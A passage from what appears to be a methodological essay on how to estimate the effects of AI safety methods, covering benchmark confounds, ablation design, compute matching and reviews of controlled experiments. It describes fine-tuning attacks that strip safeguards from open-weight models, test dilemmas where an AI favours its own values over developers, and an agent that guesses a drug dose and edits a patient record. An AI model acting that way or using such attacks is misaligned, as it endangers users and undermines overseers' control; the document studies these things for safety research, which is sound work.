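The remaining gap was statistically significant only on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5. The practice questions may have been a poor match for MMLU Pro, since most had four options and MMLU Pro questions have ten. With MMLU Pro cut to four options, the remaining gap was 1.6 points and no longer significant. Among 36 chat models, the kind that safety studies usually test, the gap fell from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

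### What the correction measures

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues can attribute the newer models' lead to test practice only if two assumptions hold. The shared practice must be long enough that earlier practice no longer matters, and practice after pretraining must work much like similar material during pretraining. The disappearance of the gap is some evidence for the first assumption.

König and colleagues raise a different objection, that a test taken after fine-tuning measures how adaptable a model is to the test task. The original question was how pretraining affects its capability. Two models can get the same score because one quickly learned what the other already knew. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reasonably answer that people rarely use base models without adapting them first. Someone who wants to know what a released chatbot will do today is still better off testing it without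 further fine-tuning.

The result can also depend on the fine-tuning data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. They propose using reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions before testing, starting with a single question with a known answer and then using the model's most common answer as the target. Fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model led their base model by 27 points on average when tested directly, but the lead almost disappeared after this reinforcement learning.

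Safety benchmarks have the same problem. The maintainers of a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reported that some fine-tuning datasets included TruthfulQA. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its own tests. The model misbehaved less on that test, but not on other measures that the training hadn't targeted. This model would look like a success in a regression that used that test's score as the outcome.

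Direct overlap is easier to deal with if the training data is available. *Similar Models Learn Differently* found that 196 of 1,000 test prompts from the BeaverTails benchmark also appeared in its safety text, and removed them before scoring. Outsiders can't do this for most released models. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) calls for disclosure, which would reveal copied questions but not dilemmas that merely resemble those in the test.

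Giving all models the same practice before testing works poorly for refusal tests. The practice would have to be refusal training, which would give models without the safety method a substitute for it and could hide a real effect. The approach suits tests of dangerous knowledge better because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so safety researchers also want to know how easily it adapts to harmful tasks.

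### Safety inherited from another model

Many developers train on text that other models wrote. This is called *distillation* when the aim is to give a student model a teacher's abilities. The student can also pick up the teacher's refusals. If the student's developer also applied its own safety method, the regression attributes safety that came from the teacher to that method, which biases the method's estimated effect upward. The bias is downward if the teacher's answers contain few refusals and the student loses some of its own.

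Distillation can also hide part of a method's effect by making the comparison group safer. Causal inference usually assumes *no interference*. In a study of released models, according to König and colleagues, this means that the treatment of one training run doesn't affect the outcomes of others. Suppose a method adds 10 points to the safety score of any model that receives it, and half of the models without it gained 6 points by learning from the outputs of a model that had it. The comparison group then scores 3 points higher on average than it otherwise would, and the regression estimates an effect of 7 points instead of 10. A method could even appear to have no effect if enough other models learned from the outputs of models that had it.

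There is evidence that gains from a teacher model can reflect more than test practice, at least for capability. In Wang and Heckel's experiments, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, still consistently outperformed their base models after the correction, while most other fine-tuned versions didn't.

The teacher's name is part of those models' names (DeepSeek-R1-Distill), so a researcher can record it. Other developers may not know how much model-written text their web data contains, and a developer that trained on a competitor's outputs has little reason to disclose it. It's probably safest to assume that some of the "untreated" models in any recent sample have received the treatment indirectly, by training on text from treated models.

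### Only the best version gets published

A developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the best will look better than one that trains a single version with the same method. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented this on Chatbot Arena, the voting website now called LMArena. The site let some companies test versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models also compete there, which they disclose.)

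Each version's score is its true quality plus some luck, and choosing the highest score tends to choose good luck:

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s₁]

Here s₁ to s_N are the scores of N similar versions. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 2 is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 is 1.54, and the best of 27 is about 2.0. With a standard deviation of 3 safety points, a developer that picks the best of 27 versions gains about 6 points without improving its method.

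Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model to Arena twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069. The difference is within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different late-stage versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Private testing also gives developers more user questions that they can train on. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Arena data in fine-tuning from 0 to 70 percent increased a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

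An outsider can remove part of this bias by testing the released model again with new questions, because luck on the first test doesn't carry over. Retesting can't remove the effect of luck in training. If one seed happened to produce a safer model, the model really is safer and will score that way on any retest, but the developer's method didn't cause the improvement. Adjusting for that would require knowing how many versions each developer tried, which developers seldom publish. Singh and colleagues want the site to limit private versions, for example to three, and to publish every score.

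Selection can also make a good method look less effective than it is. Suppose models without a method are equally likely to score 60, 70 or 80, and the method adds 10 points. If developers release only models that score at least 75, all released models without the method score 80, while those with it score 80 or 90 and average 85. The method appears to add only 5 points, because the developers who released models without it had made them safe in some other way.

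### Combinations that don't exist

Even a researcher who could measure every confounder would need models to compare. *Positivity* is the requirement that both treated and untreated models occur in the data. Once the researcher adjusts for other variables, both kinds have to occur at every combination of those variables, which König and colleagues call *conditional positivity*. Refusal training is a likely place for it to fail. Consider a sample like this:

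| Release year | Without refusal training | With refusal training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 8 models, average score 45 | 12 models, average score 65 |
| 2026 | No models | 30 models, average score 85 |

A regression on refusal training and release year fits these averages perfectly. It attributes 20 points to refusal training and 20 to the later year, so it predicts that a 2026 model without refusal training would score 65. But the sample contains no such model. If recent pretraining data contain many examples of assistants declining requests, such a model might score 80, and refusal training would add only 5 points in 2026. If newer models without refusal training are better at carrying out harmful requests, it might score 30, and refusal training would add 55. The 20-point estimate for refusal training comes entirely from the 2023 models, and adding another hundred models from 2026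 wouldn't change that if all of them had refusal training.

Base models can't fill the empty cell, because they lack the rest of post-training as well as the refusals.

Unlike hidden confounding, this problem can be detected by counting the models with and without the method in each group before running the regression, and readers can ask for those counts. However, each variable added to deal with confounding divides the sample further. Five yes-or-no variables make 32 groups, so a sample of 40 models would average 1.25 per group, and few groups would be likely to contain both a model with the method and one without it. The regression still produces an estimate by assuming that the method has the same effect in every group.

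## What does an ablation on a fixed base model identify?

Even if every recent model has had refusal training, a researcher can train copies of one base model with and without it. Each copy is an *arm* of the experiment. The treated arm gets the safety intervention, and the control arm gets something else in its place. All other settings stay the same, including the later post-training steps and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The researcher then tests every arm with the same prompts, sampling settings and graders, and compares the answers prompt by prompt.

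*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) uses two pairs of models to compare refusal training with "safe-completion" training, which focuses on whether the model's answer is safe. The two models in the controlled pair had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training data, and the type of safety training was the only intended difference. The other pair, which an outsider could also compare, consisted of two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in architecture, data and overall capability. The two pairs showed broadly similar patterns, but only the controlled pair can show that the type of safety training was responsible.

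### Why shared ancestry helps

Copies of one base model have the same architecture, pretraining data and release date, and were trained on the same text from other models, so none of these can explain a difference between the arms. The formula for omitted-variable bias is d × δ, where d is a feature's effect on safety and δ is its imbalance between the arms. For every feature the copies share, δ is zero, so the bias is zero however strongly the feature affects safety.

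The researcher doesn't need to know what the features are, so an outsider can run a valid ablation on an open-weight model whose developer has never described its training data.

Training runs still vary by chance, but the researcher decides which runs get the method, so this variation averages out over enough seeds. König and colleagues therefore conclude that a well-constructed ablation typically identifies the treatment effect by design.

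Features that both arms share can still change the size of the effect, for example if the pretraining data already contained many refusals. The developer's earlier safety training is also a shared feature when researchers start from a released chat model instead of a base model, as many do. The experiment then measures what the method adds to that training.

### The control arm

Suppose a base model refuses 60 out of 100 harmful requests. A researcher trains one copy of it on conversations in which an assistant declines such requests, and another on equally many conversations about cooking and travel. The first copy refuses 74 requests and the second refuses 68, so the safety data may not account for all of the first copy's 14-point gain. Perhaps any training on answering as an assistant makes the model more likely to decline clearly, where the base model would have continued the text.

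The safety content therefore earns 6 points, not 14. An additional arm could divide up the other 8:

| Further training | Score | Gain over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | |
| More general text of the kind used in pretraining | 63 | 3 |
| Neutral conversations in the same format as the safety data | 68 | 5 |
| Safety conversations | 74 | 6 |

The right control depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to add this training stage should compare 74 with 60. If the alternative is to train on more general text with the same computation, the relevant gain is 11 points. Showing that the model learned something from the safety content requires the neutral conversations as the control. A developer who wants to know whether the new method is better than an existing safety method should use the existing method in the control, as in OpenAI's controlled pair.

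A comparison with the untouched base model can also make a method look less effective than it is, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes lowers safety. If the neutral conversations had reduced the score to 55, the safety content would have added 19 points, but the comparison with the base model would still show a gain of 14.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used several controls to test a method with many parts. They trained a base model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a special mode identified by an invented word. Then they fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with that word in its instructions, and tested it without the word. The aim was for the model to associate the bad behaviour with the special mode and behave well otherwise.

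One control omitted the documents but kept the word in the fine-tuning instructions, and misalignment didn't fall, so the wording of the instructions can't explain the benefit. Other controls used documents about a special mode in which the AI did something harmless, such as relating every question to baking. These harmless documents reduced misalignment by 13.33 points on tests unlike the fine-tuning data, compared with 20.25 for the documents about unsafe behaviour. Without those controls, readers would have attributed all 20 points to the unsafe content.

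The closest possible control differs from the treated model only in the answers it is trained on. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, such as bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and seed. If the treated model misbehaves more than this control, the topic and format of the prompts can't explain the difference.

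However, good answers may themselves teach the model to behave better. The gap between the arms would then combine the harm from the bad answers with the benefit from the good ones. Domingues and colleagues could check for this because they also compared each arm with the model before fine-tuning. The controls had hardly changed on average, so the two effects were easy to separate here.

### Comparing the arms prompt by prompt

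The same prompts are usually hard for two copies of one base model, and a *paired comparison* makes use of this. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the control arm's score from the treated arm's score, then averages the differences. This average equals the difference between the two arms' mean scores, but its standard error is smaller than it would be if the arms were treated as independent samples.

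In the invented example, the neutral arm refused 68 of the 100 requests and the safety arm refused 74. Suppose the answers overlapped like this:

| | Safety arm refuses | Safety arm complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral arm refuses | 65 | 3 |
| Neutral arm complies | 9 | 23 |

If the two arms had answered separate random samples of requests, the standard error of the 6-point gap would be about 6.4 points. But the arms agreed on 88 requests, which tell us nothing about which one is safer. The paired standard error depends on the other 12:

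√[(0.09 + 0.03 − 0.06²) / 100] ≈ 0.034

With 100 paired requests, the standard error of the 6-point gap is 3.4 points. Without pairing, the researcher would need about three and a half times as many requests to get the same precision. Even with pairing, the gap is less than twice its standard error, so 100 requests aren't enough here. With 400 requests and the same proportions, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the gap would be clear.

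The researcher can also read the 12 requests. If the 9 new refusals all involve requests that mention weapons, the safety data may have taught the model to react to a word. The 3 requests that only the safety arm answered may show that the method made the model less safe in some respect.

Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the noise further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as an example. Without pairing or averaging, two models with about 50 percent accuracy must differ by about 11 points to reach conventional significance. Pairing alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging typically lowers it to 2 to 4 points.

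Wang also compared two versions of a model trained from the same checkpoint (a saved set of parameters). The gap between them on a software engineering test was 1.7 standard errors with pairing alone, and 3.5 after averaging each version's results over five consecutive checkpoints. These standard errors account for noise in the questions and answers, but not for random variation in training.

### What "matched compute" can mean

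Researchers who report matched compute may have matched any of several quantities, and matching one can leave another unequal.

The simplest thing to match is the number of training tokens. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained base models on documents about a set of rules, and trained a control on the same number of tokens from unrelated documents. In a later experiment with another model, though, the treated arm got 190 million tokens and the control 50 million, so part of the difference in results might come from the extra training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has a similar mismatch, since it describes some models as identical to the baseline except for an additional 1 billion tokens of training, about half of them from documents about how AI systems behave. A control trained on 1 billion more tokens of ordinary text would have shown how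 much of any change came from those documents.

Two arms trained on the same number of tokens can still get different numbers of *gradient steps*, the parameter updates made after each batch of examples. Suppose both arms get 10 million tokens in batches of 64 examples. If the safety conversations are 250 tokens long and the neutral ones 1,000, the safety arm gets 625 updates and the neutral arm about 156. The safety arm's model may change more for that reason alone.

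Stopping the safety arm after 156 updates would create a different problem, because it would miss the end of training, when researchers usually lower the learning rate. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as the learning rate falls. It's better to plan both runs to the same length from the start.

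*Total operations* also include work that doesn't update the model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference optimization, compares the model with a frozen copy of its earlier self. Running the frozen copy adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so DPO uses about a third more computation than a method without the copy. (The researcher can save much of this by running the frozen copy once and storing the results.)

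Generating the training data can take far more computation than training on it. If a model writes 16 answers to each prompt and the researcher trains on the best one, generation takes about 16 × 2 = 32 operations per parameter for each training token, in addition to the usual six for training. A control trained on ready-made answers uses less than a sixth of the total computation. It also lacks the selection step, which may improve the answers in general. In a fairer control, a model would write 16 answers to each neutral prompt and the researcher would train on the best one.

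*Tuning effort* is easy to overlook because the failed attempts don't appear in the final recipe. Developers of new optimizers had claimed that they train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer. Wen and colleagues showed that much of this advantage came from comparing against a poorly tuned AdamW. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training of a small model up to twice as fast. When they tuned every optimizer carefully, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

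Uneven tuning can also distort comparisons of safety methods. If a researcher tries ten settings for the new method and one for the control, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, picking the best of the ten adds about 4.6 points on average even if the settings make no difference. Giving both arms identical settings doesn't fully solve this, since a learning rate that suits one method may not suit the other. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared many post-training methods using the same models, data and learning rate, so a low rank there might reflect a poor match with that learning rate. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for each arm and choose among them using prompts that aren't in the final test.

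Finally, the arms may use different amounts of *computation at answer time*. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens per task than usual, and scores on several capability benchmarks kept rising well beyond the usual limits. They recommend comparing models at equal budgets and stating the rules of the test. If a safety method leads a model to reason for 2,000 tokens before answering while the control uses 500, the longer reasoning may account for the gain. The gain is still an effect of the method, but the developer could perhaps get the same benefit by letting the control reason for longer. Testing both arms at several token budgets would show whether this is so.

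Matching can also change what an ablation measures. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, added an attention gate to a small language model and narrowed other layers to keep the number of active parameters about the same. The comparison measures the benefit of the gate minus the loss from narrowing those layers. That is useful to someone with a fixed active-parameter budget, but it doesn't show whether the gate would help if the other layers kept their original width. Similarly, an arm that replaces general text with safety text measures the difference in value between the two.

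### Dividing credit between two methods

Developers often introduce several methods at once. Suppose a model scores 60 with neither of two safety methods, 70 with either one alone, and 72 with both. Perhaps both methods mainly teach the model to recognise the same disguised requests. Together they add 12 points, and there are at least three ways to divide the credit:

| Rule | Method X | Method Y | Sum |
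| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out: remove one method from the full model | 72 − 70 = 2 | 72 − 70 = 2 | 4 |
| Add-one-in: add one method to the bare model | 70 − 60 = 10 | 70 − 60 = 10 | 20 |
| Shapley value: average over both orders | (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 | (2 + 10) / 2 = 6 | 12 |

The method added first gets 10 points of credit and the other gets 2. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, averages a method's contribution over every order in which the researcher could add the methods. The credits sum to the total gain, methods that contribute equally get equal credit, and a method that never changes the score gets none. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to the settings of machine learning systems. It considers all combinations of settings, whereas earlier ablations switched them one at a time.

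Leave-one-out can fail badly when methods overlap. If either of two methods is enough to produce the same benefit, removing just one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes this point about parts of a neural network, and *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives a similar example from investment. A developer who dropped both methods because each got zero credit would lose the entire benefit.

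For a decision, though, the individual scores are more useful than the Shapley value. For a developer who already uses Y and is deciding whether to keep X, the relevant gain is the 2 points X adds on top of Y. A developer whose model has had no safety training can expect 10 points from X, if the model responds in the same way. The Shapley value of 6 points matches neither gain, but it is a reasonable way to divide credit in a report. It also depends on the starting point, and a weaker bare model would give different credits.

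What the two methods do together that they don't do separately is their *interaction*:

72 − 70 − 70 + 60 = −8

The combined score is 8 points below the 80 it would reach if the methods' effects were additive. A negative interaction like this one means that the methods partly duplicate each other. If the interaction were positive, each method would make the other more effective.

### Factorial designs

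To measure an interaction, the researcher has to train the combinations. A *full factorial design* includes all of them. For two methods, that means four arms: neither, X, Y and both. The average effect of X across these arms is (10 + 2) / 2 = 6, the same as its Shapley value. With three or more methods, the two averages can differ because they weight the combinations differently. The researcher can publish all four scores so readers can choose which to compare.

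The number of combinations doubles with each added method. Testing every combination of five methods takes 2⁵ = 32 arms, or 96 training runs at three seeds per arm. This may be affordable if the arms share one base model and differ only in post-training. If the methods change the pretraining data, each combination needs its own pretraining run, and few researchers could pay for that at full size.

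A *fractional factorial design* trains a balanced selection of the combinations. Sengupta tested five changes to a small model by training 16 of the 32 combinations, each with two seeds. Every run helps to measure every change, since each change is on in 8 of the combinations and off in the other 8. A researcher who instead trained a bare model and five versions with one change each would need 8 runs of each of the six models, or 48 in total, to estimate each effect as precisely as 16 factorial runs do.

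Testing only some of the combinations causes *aliasing*, which means that some effects can't be told apart. The extreme case is a two-method experiment with only two arms, X alone and Y alone. If X scores higher, either X helped or Y did harm, and running more seeds won't show which. Aliasing is milder in Sengupta's design, where the measured effect of each change includes any interaction among the other four, and the measured interaction of each pair includes any interaction among the other three. Researchers usually assume that interactions among three or more changes are small. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used 8 of the 16 possible combinations to test four components of a coding system, because removing components one at a time can't reveal that two of them work only as a pair.

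An ablation with a missing arm may not fully separate two possible causes. Li wanted to know whether a change in the ranking of post-training methods was due to model size or to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small set of added parameters. The 3-billion-parameter models got both full fine-tuning and LoRA, but the 7-billion-parameter models got only LoRA because the available hardware could not support full fine-tuning at that size. LoRA made little difference at the smaller size, so model size is the more likely explanation. Without the fourth arm, however, we do not know whether full fine-tuning would have produced the same ranking at the larger size.

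Interactions matter in practice. Sengupta's attention gate improved the bare model, but its average benefit across the tested combinations was close to zero.

### Effects that pass through capability

A safety method may change how capable a model is, and capability may in turn affect safety. Let T be 1 for the treated arm and 0 for the control, and let K be capability:

K = k + m × T + chance

safety = a + b × T + c × K + chance

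Here m is the method's effect on capability, c is the effect of one point of capability on safety, and b is the method's effect on safety by all other routes. Putting the first equation into the second gives the *total effect*:

total effect = b + c × m

An ablation estimates this sum because it compares the arms' safety scores without holding capability fixed. A regression that holds capability fixed is meant to estimate b alone. In the earlier example, where a method improves safety directly but reduces capability somewhat, the ablation gives the total of 3 points and the regression gives 5. Even a perfect ablation and a perfect regression can therefore give different estimates that are both correct.

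The difference matters most when b is zero. Suppose a method has no direct effect on safety but raises capability by 2 points, and each point adds 3 to the safety score. The ablation correctly measures a 6-point gain in the safety score. But the developer could have gotten the same gain from any other training that made the model equally capable, so presenting it as progress on safety would be safetywashing. An ablation controls for differences in capability that existed before the method was applied, but not for capability gains from the method itself.

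*Alignment Pretraining* reports a change in the other direction, in which adding the documents about AI behaviour lowered average performance on capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. The measured effect on safety scores includes any effect of that capability loss.

Adjusting the ablation for capability afterwards rarely works well. Both arms come from one base model, so capability may differ mainly between the arms and very little within them, which makes b and c hard to separate. A lucky run might also raise both capability and safety, and the adjusted estimate would then count luck as an effect of capability. A better approach is to add an arm that raises capability by a similar amount without safety content, for example through more mathematics training. If its safety score rises just as much, capability probably explains the gain. This still assumes that capability gained from mathematics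 affects safety in the same way as capability gained from the safety method.

Domingues and colleagues report capability, coherence and refusals next to their misalignment scores, so readers can see what else changed. They also sensibly leave incoherent answers out of the scores, because nonsense from a damaged model isn't the behaviour they want to measure. But the filter applies after training. If one arm gives more incoherent answers than the other, their scores no longer cover quite the same prompts, and the difference between the scores may partly reflect which prompts dropped out.

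### What an ablation can't show

An effect measured on a small model may not carry over to a larger one, partly because some behaviours appear only above a certain size, as König and colleagues point out. If a small model shows no deceptive behaviour in either arm of an experiment, a method against deception will show no benefit, even if it would work well on a larger model. Settings may not carry over either, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they applied a configuration tuned on one model to a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

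An ablation's result also depends on the rest of the training recipe. Baines and colleagues found that their rule documents influenced a model much less when the last stage of training was reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. An ablation that stopped at supervised fine-tuning would have overestimated the benefit for a developer who uses reinforcement learning.

An ablation cannot separate the effects of changes that the researcher made together. OpenAI's controlled pair replaced all of the refusal training with safe-completion training. If the new training uses both different examples and a different scoring rule, the experiment measures only their combined effect. Finding out which part matters would require more experimental arms.

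Researchers often test a cheaper version of the intervention, such as fine-tuning a finished model on documents that a developer would add to pretraining. The comparison between the arms is still fair, but the cheaper version may have a different effect. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where experimenters fine-tune a model on the same private records several times. Models memorise such records more than they would after a single pass early in pretraining, so these experiments tend to overestimate how much private data a model leaks. The timing of safety data can also matter. In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents about AI behaviour had a larger effect on the base model when they came near the end of training than when they were spread throughout, so an experiment that adds them late may overestimate their effect in ordinary pretraining.

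## What have controlled safety experiments found?

Researchers have run ablations at every stage of training, and the amount of compute each run needs largely determines how well they can control for chance. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that pretraining one model with 6.9 billion parameters takes about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip built for AI. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) completed 480 post-training runs on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in a total of about 9,600 hours on older chips. Researchers therefore tend to train only one model per condition when they study pretraining data, but can repeat each condition with several seeds when they study post-training.

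### Removing dangerous knowledge

Existing safeguards on open-weight models usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether a model withstands more fine-tuning if it never learned the dangerous material. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text.

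The control arm trained on all the documents. For the treated arm, the researchers listed technical terms from papers on risky biology and removed every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42 percent of the web documents and 9.36 percent of the documents in the final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored many of them, which reduced the share removed from that phase to 4.96 percent. The filtered arms repeated some of the remaining text so that every arm trained on 550 billion tokens. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the training compute.

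The outcome measure was the biology part of WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge that also appears in *Safetywashing*. Each question has four options, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest gets 46 percent right. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the options from the model and compares the probability it assigns to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

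The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by post-training methods. The main alternative was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The researchers saw no loss in the filtered models' performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

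This is about as well controlled as a pretraining ablation gets, but the arms differ in more than dangerous content. The strong filter also removed a lot of ordinary technical biology, and repeats of other text replaced what was removed. A control arm that lost equally many harmless science documents would show how much the dangerous ones mattered. The milder filter partly controls for this, because in the final phase the removed documents were replaced with flagged ones that had passed the classifier, which kept the share of scientific text similar. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to keep as much biology as possible, but may not matter to one who only wants the model to lack dangerous knowledge.

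Each arm was a single pretrained model. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning attack four times, so their error bars cover random variation in the attack but not in pretraining. Variation between pretraining runs is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in resistance, but it could easily mask a loss of a point or so in general ability.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information included in their prompts. Given the abstract of a biology paper, they answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. However, no combination held up when the models were first fine-tuned and then given the abstract along with the questions.

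### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has a weaker record when the aim is to change how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering with several other changes to the pretraining data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm, producing 100 billion tokens of new text. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request, and turned those conversations into short moral lessons. They also inserted a special tag into harmful passages during pretraining, so that when the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure can steer away from words that make the tag more likely.

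Attacks succeeded 38.8 percent of the time before these changes and 8.4 percent after them. Standard benchmark scores didn't fall, though the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. The 30-point drop is the combined effect of all the changes, and the paper reports separate ablations for the individual parts. The tag also makes a matched comparison harder, since a model that never saw it in training can't use the search procedure that depends on it. Any advantage from that procedure would come partly from extra computation at answer time.

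*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, kept the underlying data fixed and varied only the timing of the interventions. A difference between the resulting models therefore can't come from one having been trained on better safety data.

O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on the models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and they remained vulnerable to prompts with many examples of bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that facts and tendencies respond differently to filtering. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model may even need to have seen bad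 behaviour in order to avoid it.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from comparing two experiments that differ in model size, data, filter and test. This comparison has the same weakness as any comparison of separately built models. A direct test would use the same training recipe in each arm, but filter out facts in one and bad behaviour in another.

### Adding text about how AI systems behave

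*Alignment Pretraining* compares filtering training data with adding to it, using one training recipe and studying one kind of tendency. The web has many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on them might learn that AI assistants act this way. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI chose the bad action in one model's synthetic documents and the good action in the other's.

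The test has 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 non-textbook questions, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents per arm describing similar situations. They generated none for the 1,503 textbook questions, which serve as a held-out set.

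| Arm | Base model, questions with matching documents | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, questions with matching documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Each figure is the share of questions on which the model chose the bad action. In the last column, all four arms had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

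The filtered arm got as many tokens as the ordinary one, while the two arms with added documents got 5.5 billion more, or 1 percent. That is too little extra compute to matter, but no arm got synthetic text about something else as a control. The two arms with added documents are still fair controls for each other, because they got similar documents in similar amounts, and the documents differ mainly in how the AI in them behaves. The gap between these two arms was 42 points in the base models and 12 points after post-training.

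The documents about badly behaved AI made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training, the model trained on them was 13 points better than the one trained on ordinary text. An ablation that tested only the base model would therefore have got the direction of the effect wrong for a finished chatbot. When the researchers added the same kind of documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, the finished model was worse than the ordinary one, at 42 percent.

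The results suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. They could also be due to chance, because each arm is a single training run and the error bars cover only variation across eight ways of presenting the questions. In the arm that read about bad behaviour throughout, the rate of bad choices dropped sharply early in the final phase, even though the share of such documents stayed the same. The researchers have no good explanation for this drop. Training that arm again with another seed would be the obvious check, but it would take another 20,000 hours.

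The drop from 45 to 9 percent calls for caution because the baseline is close to the 50 percent that a model would get by guessing. A model that picked by position would also score 50, since every question appeared with its options in both orders, and the ordinary arm was the most inclined to pick that way. Part of the improvement may therefore be that the treated model had learned which option an AI is supposed to prefer, while the baseline had no clear idea.

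The documents also resemble the test, since the same model wrote both, in the same format and about similar dilemmas. The test questions were held out, so memorised scenarios can't explain the whole benefit. But the benefit was much smaller when the researchers instead used novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, or stories about a virtuous character, and they accept that similarity to the test may be the main reason. This is another case of training on the test task, except that here the practice is part of the treatment.

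Some capability benchmarks changed more than the average across all seven. Adding the good documents throughout pretraining left instruction-following scores unchanged, but lowered scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 85 to 74 percent, and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 66 to 55 percent. The treated model was also trained on its data in a different order, and without repeat runs it is unclear how much of the loss is due to that.

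The arm with ordinary text started from the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had already pretrained for *Deep Ignorance*. Reusing that model saved a great deal of money, but anything unusual about its pretraining run could affect both experiments, so they aren't fully independent evidence about pretraining data.

The researchers also ran their test on released models. OLMo-2 7B, which an outside developer built without this method, made the bad choice 8 percent of the time under the same instruction, about the same as the treated arm. Someone who compared only those two models would see no benefit from the method. The ablation, which compares the treated arm with a model built from nearly the same recipe, shows a 25-point benefit.

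### Whether safety training survives what comes next

Earlier experiments with chatbots found that the next stage of post-training often erases the gains from safety training. Plaut studied agents, which act through software tools, using ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new dose. A careful agent would ask for it, but a Qwen model without safety training guessed 1,500 milligrams and changed the record.

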